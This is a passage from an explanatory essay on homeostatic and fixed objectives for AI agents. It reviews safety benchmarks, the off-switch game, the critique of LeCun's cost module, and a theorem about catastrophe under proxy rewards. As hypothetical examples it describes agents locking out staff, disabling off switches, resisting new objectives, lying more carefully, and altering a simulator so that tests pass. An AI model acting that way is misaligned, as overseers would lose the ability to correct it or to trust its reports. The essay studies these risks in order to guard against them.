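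Extra rewards also shift the level at which a homeostatic agent settles. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ for tasty food, regardless of the body's state. With a squared drive and meals of size $K$, this has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. For example, a bonus of 4 on a 2-unit meal raises the agent's resting level by 1. Adding a small reward for activity to an otherwise homeostatic cost also effectively changes the set point.

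The theorem describes the best possible policy, but an agent that is still learning might harm itself badly before finding it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore simulated agents that started with no knowledge and could move only one unit up or down at a time. One agent started 30 units from its set point and never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. An agent choosing at random rarely takes many steps in the same direction, and each time it turns back it has already learned that the outward step was punishing. The agents also stayed within bounds without discounting, so the good behaviour can persist even when the theorem doesn't apply. But the result relies on small steps. An agent that could move 100 units in one action might reach a dangerous state before learning to avoid it.

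### Homeostasis in a simulated body

Later researchers combined the same definition of reward with deep learning. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used this reward to train a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena. The robot chose the force on each of its eight joints twenty times a second. It had two nutrient levels, red and blue, and replenished them by reaching balls of the matching colour.

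Both levels had a set point of 0. Each ball added 0.1 to one level, about as much as that level lost in 33 seconds. The robot died if either level went below −1 or above +1, so a robot that started at the set point and ate nothing would last five and a half minutes. The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using the joints. A ball therefore added 3 to the reward when the robot was 0.2 short of that nutrient, and subtracted 1 when the robot was already at the set point.

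With this reward, the robots foraged in ways that biologists have measured in animals. An animal whose only food has the wrong balance of nutrients must eat too much of one, too little of the other, or something in between, and species differ in how they compromise. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced three such compromises by changing the robot's metabolism while keeping the reward formula the same. In one version, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers could also shift the long-term diet by changing the weights on the two nutrients.

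This is good evidence that a homeostatic cost can guide a fairly complicated body over a long period, and that designers can predict some of the results. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the robot ate each ball on contact and so could not hoard food, and the arena had no people for it to obstruct.

### Can agents learn when to stop?

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, turned the idea into a set of safety tests. He argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In his eight main benchmarks, an agent on a walled grid with 25 squares inside the walls looks for things like food and water while avoiding various kinds of excess. In one, the agent loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high.

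Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps per trial. He compared them with an agent that moved at random and with a short set of handwritten rules. In a preliminary task where more food was always better, the best trained agents scored 19.88, almost the same as the rules. The homeostatic task went very differently:

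| Agent | Unlimited food | Food within limits | Food and drink within limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Trained agents, best | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| Trained agents, worst | 0.50 | −92.35 | −184.61 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that the limits were easy to respect, but after a million training steps the agents did no better than chance. Using the same layout for training and testing helped one agent reach −72.91, which is still a very poor score. The language model GPT-4o mini scored 19.95 with unlimited food and −92.75 with limits, though Pihlakas could run only one trial of each.

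Homeostatic costs can work, since Yoshida and colleagues' robots coped with a harder body. One possible reason is that their reward responds immediately to every meal, whereas an agent penalised only for being outside a range may get little feedback until it is nearly back inside. The averages also do not distinguish agents that starved from agents that overate. But the results do show that giving an agent a satiable objective does not guarantee that the agent will be satiable. Pihlakas also mentions experiments in which a trained agent did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, which would be a poor record for a safety feature.

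*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and asked language models to keep a level near a target. At each step the model chose how much to add, and then the level changed randomly by between −5 and +3, so it fell by 1 on average if the model added nothing. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. Once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of deviation at every step. Going from 10 to 11 units above the target would earn 1 point and lose 110. The model could not remove anything, so after a large overshoot it had to wait for the level to drift down.

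*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports tests of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on this task, in ten runs of 100 steps each. The models saw the rules and their full history, including every reward. Both largely succeeded with a single target. With two independent targets, both typically did well for a while and then began pushing one level far beyond its target. One model increased its dose at every step. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other level, and once this behaviour started it usually continued to the end of the run.

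Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to maximising. They identified these patterns partly by reading the logs, and the evidence for either explanation is thin. Both models were small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better. More importantly, the targets were in the models' instructions, and the models could act without calculating the penalty, whereas a planner with a hardwired cost would calculate it first. BioBlue is therefore a better argument against relying on instructions to keep a language model within a limit than against building the limit into a cost.

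Some goals, such as a company's income, have no natural set point. For these, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before. In their test, a unit was worth about 0.91 points when the agent had 110 units and would be worth about 0.09 if it had 1,100. The models often pursued one of two such goals and ignored the other, though a hint to balance them helped a lot. Diminishing returns encourage an agent to spread its effort across goals but don't give it a stopping point, because the next unit is always worth something.

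### What a satisfied agent might still do

The refrigerator controller is safe largely because it can do so little. Suppose a hospital replaced it with a capable planning agent whose only cost is the squared difference between the temperature and 5 °C. If the temperature is exactly 5 °C now, the present cost is zero, but the agent's cost also covers the predicted future, when the temperature may rise.

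Say there is a one in 1,000 chance each day of a power cut that warms the refrigerator to 15 °C for a day, at a cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.1 per day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 10 over the whole future. The agent will therefore favour any plan that removes the risk at a cost below 10. It might sensibly ask for a backup battery, but it might also divert electricity from the rest of the ward. Nurses who open the door let warm air in, so locking them out would lower the cost too.

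The drive in this example is working correctly. Keramati and Gutkin regard such foresight as one of their model's strengths. In one simulation, an agent at its normal temperature learned to start warming itself when it received a signal that a cooling drug was coming. An agent that waited until its temperature fell would regulate it poorly. But the claim that a satisfied agent has no reason to act is then true only of an agent that does not look ahead. Critics of fixed objectives make a similar but broader point about instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as resources and control.

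The agent can also keep acting to gain precision. At 5.01 °C the cost is 0.0001, and if the agent has nothing else to do and acting adds nothing to its cost, it will try to remove even that. It could also order better thermometers, because uncertainty about the temperature adds to the expected cost. With a typical measurement error of 0.1 °C, the expected squared deviation is 0.01 even when the display shows exactly 5.

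The set point still limits how much the agent can gain. Removing the risk of power cuts gains it at most 10, so it would not accept a cost of 11 to do so. An agent rewarded for each vaccine it refrigerates could gain more and more by acquiring refrigerators. However, a bounded gain holds an agent back only if the drastic plan adds to its cost, and in this example locking out the nurses adds nothing.

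### Tolerance bands, competing drives and limits on effort

A tolerance band removes the incentive for needless precision. If the cost is zero anywhere between 2 and 8 °C, the agent gains nothing by moving the temperature from 5.01 to 5 °C. BioBlue and most household thermostats use such a band. The band helps less with the power cut, which still takes the temperature 7 degrees above the upper limit. If the cost is the square of the excess, it falls from 100 to 49, and the agent still has a reason to lock the door.

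Designers could also put a band around the risk, for example by having the agent treat any daily chance of failure below one in 10,000 as zero. The agent would then stop reducing the risk once a backup battery had brought it below that level. This seems reasonable for a refrigerator but less so for a guardrail against fatal accidents, since a daily chance of one in 10,000 means roughly one fatal accident every 27 years for each machine.

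Giving the agent several drives raises the total cost of drastic plans. If the refrigerator agent also has a drive for staff access, locking the door lowers the cost from one drive but raises it from the other. Squaring the deviations favours compromise, since a single deviation of 4 adds 16 to the total cost while four deviations of 1 add only 4. Pihlakas proposes treating many safety objectives as soft constraints, whose weight rises steeply as the agent moves away from the acceptable range. A small gain in performance could then justify a small deviation but is unlikely to justify a large one.

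This works less well when one of the goals is insatiable, as commercial goals often are. Suppose an agent earns 10 points at its task for each unit it deviates from a safety set point, and the safety cost is the square of the deviation, $x$. The agent will maximise $10x - x^2$ and settle at a deviation of 5. If a better method lets it earn 20 points per unit, it will settle at 10, so greater skill moves it further from the set point. A hard limit on the deviation would prevent this, provided designers know where to put it.

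Using several drives also protects only what the designers thought to include. The agent that cannot lock out the nurses may still take electricity from a neighbouring ward if no drive covers that ward. Each added drive gives the agent another condition to secure. An agent responsible for both temperature and access might track the nurses' movements so that it can cool the refrigerator before they arrive.

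Adding a cost for effort addresses the problem more directly. There is a precedent in biology, where a cell that makes too many repair proteins loses fitness. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* (Szekely, Sheftel and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a trade-off between effectiveness and economy. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models rats' appetite for salt and likewise subtracts a cost for approaching a drinking tube and drinking from it. If each action cost the refrigerator agent 0.01, it would no longer correct deviations below 0.1 °C. But insurance worth up to 10 would still justify nearly 1,000 actions. A cost high enough to rule that out might also make the agent neglect ordinary repairs.

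Designers could instead limit the planner's effort by having it accept the first plan with a low enough predicted cost. This saves computing time and avoids a search for ever more elaborate plans, but it does not favour mild plans over drastic ones. For example, the planner will lock the door if it happens to evaluate that plan before the one involving the battery.

Effort is also hard to define for software. Yoshida and colleagues could penalize their robot for the force in its joints because the joints did all the work. An agent with access to a computer network could write a second program without an effort penalty and have it guard the refrigerator continuously. Writing the program might take a few dozen actions, and then the first agent could rest. Designers can try to prevent this by penalizing the agent for everything its programs do, and the agent's other drives would also penalize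 the plan if the second program were likely to get in the nurses' way. Both safeguards require the agent to predict correctly what the program will do before starting it.

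## The case against fixing the objective of a capable agent

The refrigerator agent could gain by locking out the nurses, even though nobody had given it a drive to control people. Critics of fixed objectives expect almost any objective to create similar incentives once an agent is capable enough. Some want designers to learn to write better costs, while others think a capable agent should not treat any written cost as final.

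### How a harmless drive leads to control

Instrumental convergence applies to survival as well as to resources and control. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goals would lead a capable agent to protect itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the reason: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot can therefore have a reason to avoid being destroyed even if it has no fear of death.

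Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies this to hunger, pain and curiosity, three of the drives LeCun suggests. If a robot with a low battery predicts that staff may not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to do so, or by securing a charger it can use without asking. A robot that avoids pain has a similar reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to get away from people who give it dull work.

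Byrnes thinks deleting the three drives would not help much. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and the jobs people want done, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) generalizes the point by treating the chance of a human override as a cost under almost any goal, because an override may stop the agent from achieving it.

An agent's incentive to disable its off switch depends on how much it would lose by being shut down. Suppose a hospital robot gains 10 from each delivery, and there is a 1% chance that staff will switch it off before the next one. Disabling the switch gains it 0.1 on average, so a guardrail cost of 1 for touching the switch is enough to deter it. Now suppose the robot plans 10,000 deliveries ahead and the 1% chance is of a permanent shutdown at the start. Disabling the switch now gains it 1,000, and a guardrail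 cost of 1 is too small to deter it. A hard constraint would still work if it covered every way of disabling the switch.

One reply is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them are good colleagues. Byrnes answers that most people also care about others and about following norms. Sociopaths feel hunger as well, but treating them kindly does not make them kind. If he is right, much of the safety of LeCun's design depends on the cost terms for empathy and social behaviour, which are the hardest to write.

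### Kindness as code

LeCun's paper describes those terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how a designer might implement them. In his version, workers watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are experiencing joy and whether someone is praising the robot. The designers combine the ratings into one score, train a neural network to predict it, freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

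A robot could do very well on this score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip. They would look happy, thank the robot and stay close to it. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the robot to avoid plans of this kind, though he does not predict this particular one.

Designers could add the heroin ward to the training data with a bad rating, but they would then have to think of the next such case. A planner searches for whatever scores well, including scenes unlike any that the workers rated. In another of Byrnes's examples, the robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures make the frozen network give absurdly high scores. An adversarial example is an input tuned to fool a network. Here the agent would find such inputs without an attacker, just by lowering its cost. Freezing the network prevents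 drift, but it also preserves each flaw for as long as the agent runs.

The critic is open to the same kind of error, and might assign a low cost to an unfamiliar plan because its training included nothing similar. A penalty on unfamiliar plans would reduce the danger, and the 13 cm limit on the arm's movements in *V-JEPA 2* works in much this way. That arm isn't expected to invent anything, but Byrnes worries that an effective penalty would also stop an agent built for more ambitious work from making new connections or doing research, which is what people would want it for.

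Byrnes's objections are arguments rather than experimental results, and they concern his own reconstruction of the design. A reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's representations instead of video, which raises the separate problem that those representations change as the agent learns. A failure in a guessed design is weak evidence that every version would fail. Still, anyone who claims that the design is safe needs a reason to expect the kindness terms to work, and LeCun's paper doesn't give one.

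Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives a simpler example of the difficulty. In practice, a penalty for lying is usually a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when somebody or something detects the lie. The agent may therefore learn to lie more carefully.

People often behave well even when nobody could catch them. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, Byrnes imagines someone who can get a bubble tea for their spouse by secretly destroying a planet of happy aliens. Most people would refuse, and he suggests they would do so because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. Such a cost responds to what the agent believes as well as to what others can observe. LeCun's cost module might be able to respond to beliefs in this way, since it takes the agent's own representations as input, but designers would have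 to know which part of a representation stood for a lie.

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people's innate drives produce compassion at least sometimes, and he still held this view in 2026. He has called this argument from human compassion decent but not strong. For all he knows, people become kind only if they grow up with a human body in a human community, which would be hard to arrange for an AI. He therefore wants researchers to solve this problem before they make such agents more capable. He objects to fixing a cost that nobody knows how to write, which leaves open whether a better one would be safe.

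### A theorem about fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that even good designers could not specify enough of what they want. In its model, the designer's true reward $r^*$ scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. An outcome can be the whole record of what the agent observes. The agent does not know $r^*$ and receives a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ instead. It then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

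Both rewards score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. They measure the detail in the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward, $I(r^*;\hat{r})$, the number of bits it reveals about what the designer wants. A message of $k$ bits, whether code or human ratings, can convey at most $k$ bits of this information.

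Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best average result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls to the floor and stays there, which is useless but does little harm. The "primordial value" $\bar{V}$ is the best average result when a fully capable agent pursues a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. Such an agent might change the world beyond recognition. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two baselines. Depending on the threshold, a catastrophic result could be ruin or only somewhat worse than leaving the robot on the floor.

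Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can reach the threshold on average only if

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar{V}+\tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right), \qquad d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over the possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

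A restaurant guide shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one restaurant in 100 is acceptable and one in 1,000 is open tonight, but the guide's writer doesn't know which ones are open. A single recommendation is nearly useless, because that restaurant is probably closed. The guide must list about 1,000 acceptable restaurants for one of them to be open on average. In a simplified version of the proof, where $\bar{\sigma}$ drops out, a guide that leads to an acceptable meal half the time needs at least 2.3 bits for each of the 1,000 entries, or about 2,300 bits (less than 300 bytes) in total.

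This is a minor obstacle. Even if only one restaurant in a million were open, the requirement would rise to only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. The bound becomes impractical only when acceptable outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to bring about.

Marklund and colleagues argue that both are true of a capable coding agent. An outcome would be the full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions. But the second factor in the formula depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long each takes to describe. With a threshold of one half, the factor reaches a terabyte only if about one outcome in $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$ is acceptable. That is conceivable for raw recordings, since almost every possible terabyte of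 data is noise, but much less plausible once a designer can rule out the noise with one short instruction.

Their account of how such an agent would fail is easier to believe. They imagine an agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent could reduce them by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This might cause a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

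The same reasoning suggests that limiting the agent's abilities should help. Marklund and colleagues prove that it can, and call the result "Goldilocks' law". They penalise the agent for departing from a simple policy chosen in ignorance. As long as some of the best such policies turn out better than others, a suitable proxy with very little information can produce a better result than $V_0$. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that results start to improve as the agent begins to optimise it. It does not show how far the agent can safely go, which a designer would need to know.

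### Does the theorem cover an intrinsic cost?

The theorem formally applies to a cost defined on states. In LeCun's design, the total cost of a plan scores a whole sequence of states, and that sequence can serve as an outcome. The designers also write the intrinsic cost before the agent learns about its world, as the theorem requires.

The theorem's assumption about preferences fits less well. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. A designer who told the robot that hitting a patient at 3 km/h was bad would have told it nothing about hitting one at 4 km/h. LeCun's approach relies on the opposite assumption, since a few lines of code for a proximity term cover every corridor.

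Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of outcomes but not at all between them. They argue that any one group may still be very hard to attain, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group such as "nobody gets hit" contains a vast number of outcomes, and a robot in a corridor can nearly always reach one of them by stopping. That would make $p_{\text{att}}$ close to 1 and reduce the bound to a few bits.

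The difficulty is that the true reward has to be the same throughout a group. This may be roughly true for a corridor robot, because hitting people is most of the harm it can do. But an agent that runs an energy grid can cause a disaster without hitting anyone. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against a fixed guardrail on a machine with few ways to do harm, but stronger evidence against a fixed objective for an agent that can affect almost anything.

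With a satiable cost, the result depends on how the agent chooses between equally good plans. Thousands of plans might keep the vaccine refrigerator within its range at zero cost. In the theorem, the agent breaks such ties using a fixed list unrelated to the designer's wishes, so it may pick a plan with terrible side effects. A real planner could instead do nothing whenever doing nothing was among the best plans, which would usually be safe for a refrigerator. But an agent that looks ahead will find few exact ties, because nearly every plan leaves a slightly different risk of the temperature rising. The preference for doing nothing would matter only if the designers also made the agent ignore small differences in risk.

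Costs on actions fall outside the theorem. A rule against sending any command to the motors is short and makes the robot harmless in every environment, but it also makes the robot useless. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that evaluate actions, such as imitating what people do, with consequentialist ones, which evaluate results. They also explain that developers will want consequentialist objectives because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Designers can combine a reward for results with costs on actions, but the agent will then look for harmful results that the permitted actions can produce. It is also hard to define a bad action without mentioning its result, because the same motor command can swing an arm through empty air or hit a nurse.

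Byrnes suggests a compromise in which the agent scores a plan partly on what happens while it carries the plan out. In *Reward Function Design*, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips also checks how well each plan fits the idea that people will remain in control. If it instead checked whether people will end up in control, it could seize power now and hand it back much later. LeCun's planner could make this distinction because it counts the cost of every step. But in a weighted sum, enough paperclips could still outweigh a short takeover.

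### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give the agent a definite objective. In his approach, the agent aims to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. Its ultimate source of information about them, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), is human behaviour. When somebody reaches for the off switch, the agent learns something about what that person wants.

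*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this as a simple game. A robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it is considering an action without knowing the action's value to that human. It can act at once, ask and let the human decide, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

Suppose a hospital robot finds an unlabelled tray of vials and considers throwing it away. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the tray is rubbish, in which case throwing it away is worth 10 to the staff. If somebody needs the vials, throwing them away is worth −20. A nurse knows whether anybody needs the vials.

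| Robot's choice | Tray is rubbish (80%) | Somebody needs it (20%) | Average value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Throw it away | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Ask the nurse | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the nurse will stop the robot in exactly the cases where acting would do harm. With $U$ for the value of the action, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to a rational human is

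$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

which gives the smaller of 8 and 4 here. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot with a fixed reward of 10 for clearing trays has no such incentive. As far as it is concerned, asking can only cost it the reward, so it has a reason to disable the switch if there is any chance that the nurse will say no.

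The result is less reassuring when the nurse makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in either case, asking is worth $8 - 12e$, and the robot will ask only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Suppose the robot becomes 98% sure that the tray is rubbish. Acting at once is then worth 9.4 and asking is worth $9.8 - 10.2e$, so the robot will act without asking if she is wrong more than about 4% of the time. That is reasonable if the robot knows better than the nurse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off. But the robot will also ignore the nurse if its 98% confidence is mistaken.

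The incentive also shrinks as the robot learns, from 4 to 0.4 in this example with a perfect nurse. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for very capable agents because they would have a great many.

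The game also assumes that the nurse knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The user knows only which version she has, and the assistant knows only which version the code is for. These are the values of running it:

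| User's system | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user, because it knows, and she does not, that the code can't do much damage. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the AI defer less often. They assume that the human and the AI cannot tell each other everything they know. If they could, the problem in this example would disappear.

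Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot has no other source of information. If it had one, it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

The off-switch result also has a more basic limitation. It requires an agent that is already trying to serve a human's preferences, and nobody knows how to build one reliably (*Corrigibility Transformation*, 2025). Designers would have to fix that aim in advance, along with the rule that turns human behaviour into evidence of those preferences. If the rule treated every smile as approval, the agent could go wrong in much the same way as Byrnes's frozen network. Under objective uncertainty, designers therefore have to get a method of learning costs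 right instead of a list of costs, but later evidence can correct some of their mistakes.

Learning the objective from people has a disadvantage too. The agent has to decide whether to believe an invented story about why the people in a corridor do not count, whereas such a story can't affect LeCun's hardwired proximity term. Designers could combine the two approaches by fixing a few guardrails and leaving the agent uncertain about the rest.

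### Treating the written cost as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent can be uncertain about its objective even when somebody has written one down. The paper assumes that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward does not penalise it. When the robot meets lava on the shortest route, a literal reading of the reward sends it straight through. With inverse reward design, the robot asks itself which true rewards could have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that

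$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\,]\big)$$

where $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the set she would have wanted, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind. The path $\xi$ is the one the robot takes there when it follows her weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts features such as squares of grass along it. A larger $\beta$ means that Alice is better at writing rewards. In words, she is likely to write a reward that makes the robot behave well in the places she was thinking of.

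None of those places contained lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour. The robot can therefore conclude that Alice's reward gives it no information about lava. Suppose it thinks the reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20. The average is zero, so a robot that planned using the average would cross lava to save a few steps, despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible, so it goes around the lava.

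"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on small grid maps where 5% of the squares are lava, although the training map had none. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also did better when they had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The hardest version first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, so some of the lava looked like the target, and both kinds of robot did worse.

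A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the method in that direction. The method also works only if the rewards the robot considers include something close to the true one. In these experiments, every candidate was a simple weighted sum of features. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would capture what Alice wanted. The method also assumes that designers make simple, random errors, but real designers may consistently overlook the same things.

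Inverse reward design, applied to a guardrail, would let the hospital robot detect when it was outside the conditions its designers had considered. Suppose they wrote the proximity term for corridors and somebody sends the robot into an operating theatre. If it followed the term literally, it would keep its distance from the surgeon it is supposed to hand instruments to. With inverse reward design, it would treat the term as evidence of what its designers wanted and could check whether the term still applied. But it could also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the term did not apply in a crowded emergency department.

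### What defenders of fixed costs can answer

LeCun's case depends largely on iteration, which the theorem does not rule out. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a reward to prevent a particular failure once they have found it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to find in advance. They assume that the designer specifies the objective once, and they list continual updating as a promising way to avoid the problem. LeCun's designers could do something similar by revising the intrinsic cost between generations of robots.

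One reader of Byrnes's post proposed treating an immutable cost as one that changes very slowly, under careful governance. The reader also suggested updating the world model less often, perhaps once every five years, so that people could keep up. Such infrequent updates would considerably limit the agent's ability to learn, which is its main attraction.

Iteration also works only if the agent lets people correct it. An agent with a fixed cost has the same kind of reason to resist a new cost as to resist shutdown, because the new cost would lead it to do things that score badly on the old one. Byrnes also worries that researchers may learn how to build very capable agents before they learn how to write safe costs for them, and that by then it may be too late for trial and error.

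Defenders can also limit what the agent does. A controller in a chemical plant that can only open and close valves has few routes to power, and engineers can study most of the ways it might fail. This is close to what Goldilocks' law recommends, and it suits AMI Labs' intended industrial customers. But the safety of such limited agents does not support LeCun's larger claim, which also covers machines that surpass people in every domain. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, would avoid the problem by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. LeCun instead advises giving AI systems objectives and hardwiring the guardrails.

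A further reply is that guardrails only have to prevent the worst outcomes and keep people able to correct the rest, not encode everything people care about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this by proving that a small set of objectives is enough to make an agent accept correction in a one-step version of the off-switch game. One condition it defines is that the off switch works, meaning that if the agent waits and the human says "off", the agent ends up off. This condition is far shorter than a description of human values, and most people would agree on it.

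The reply is strongest when the agent's remaining options are mostly harmless. Suppose that one possible outcome in a million is acceptable and a guardrail rules out 99% of the bad ones. About 10,000 bad outcomes then remain for every acceptable one. An agent that stays close to what people already do may never reach them, but one that searches widely for the best score on an imperfect task objective could still find one.

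A guardrail that protects the off switch lets people stop the agent in such cases, but only if they can tell that something is wrong. In the energy-grid example, the outage count would be falling and every test would pass, so the engineers would have no obvious reason to use the switch.

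## Do innate drives keep serving their purpose in animals and people?

LeCun compares guardrails to instincts, and animals are the only agents that have run on hardwired costs for a very long time. Animals learn throughout their lives, but learning does not eliminate hunger, thirst or pain. If these drives still serve their purpose in an animal as inventive as a human, that is good evidence for his proposal. They work very well in the conditions in which they evolved, but new foods and technology have separated several of them from the needs they once served.

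### Drives that work

The concentration of salts in the blood must stay within narrow limits, and people keep it there without knowing what it is. In *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) describe two small brain structures that detect a rise in the body's sodium level and trigger thirst. The brain also releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Much of this happens early, as Yang, Wang and Oka explain in *Predicting changes in osmolality* (2021). Several bites of food are enough to cause thirst, and the circuits that control vasopressin respond to eating and drinking before the blood has detectably changed.

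Rats have a separate drive for salt. They normally avoid concentrated salt water, but Duriez and colleagues note that rats drink it avidly after a drug has depleted their sodium. A depleted rat's brain responds to the first taste with a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. The rat apparently does not have to learn by trial and error that it needs salt.

Body temperature shows how a fixed drive can direct learning. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that prepares for a cooling drug, based on an animal experiment. Each day, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and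 the animals' temperature rose above normal. The target temperature was innate and the response to the cue was learned. LeCun wants roughly the same split between the intrinsic cost and the critic.

Striking evidence for hardwiring comes from people who lack a drive. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, because of mutations in a gene that pain-sensing nerves need. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting themselves as young children, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The boy whose case prompted the research performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died on his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

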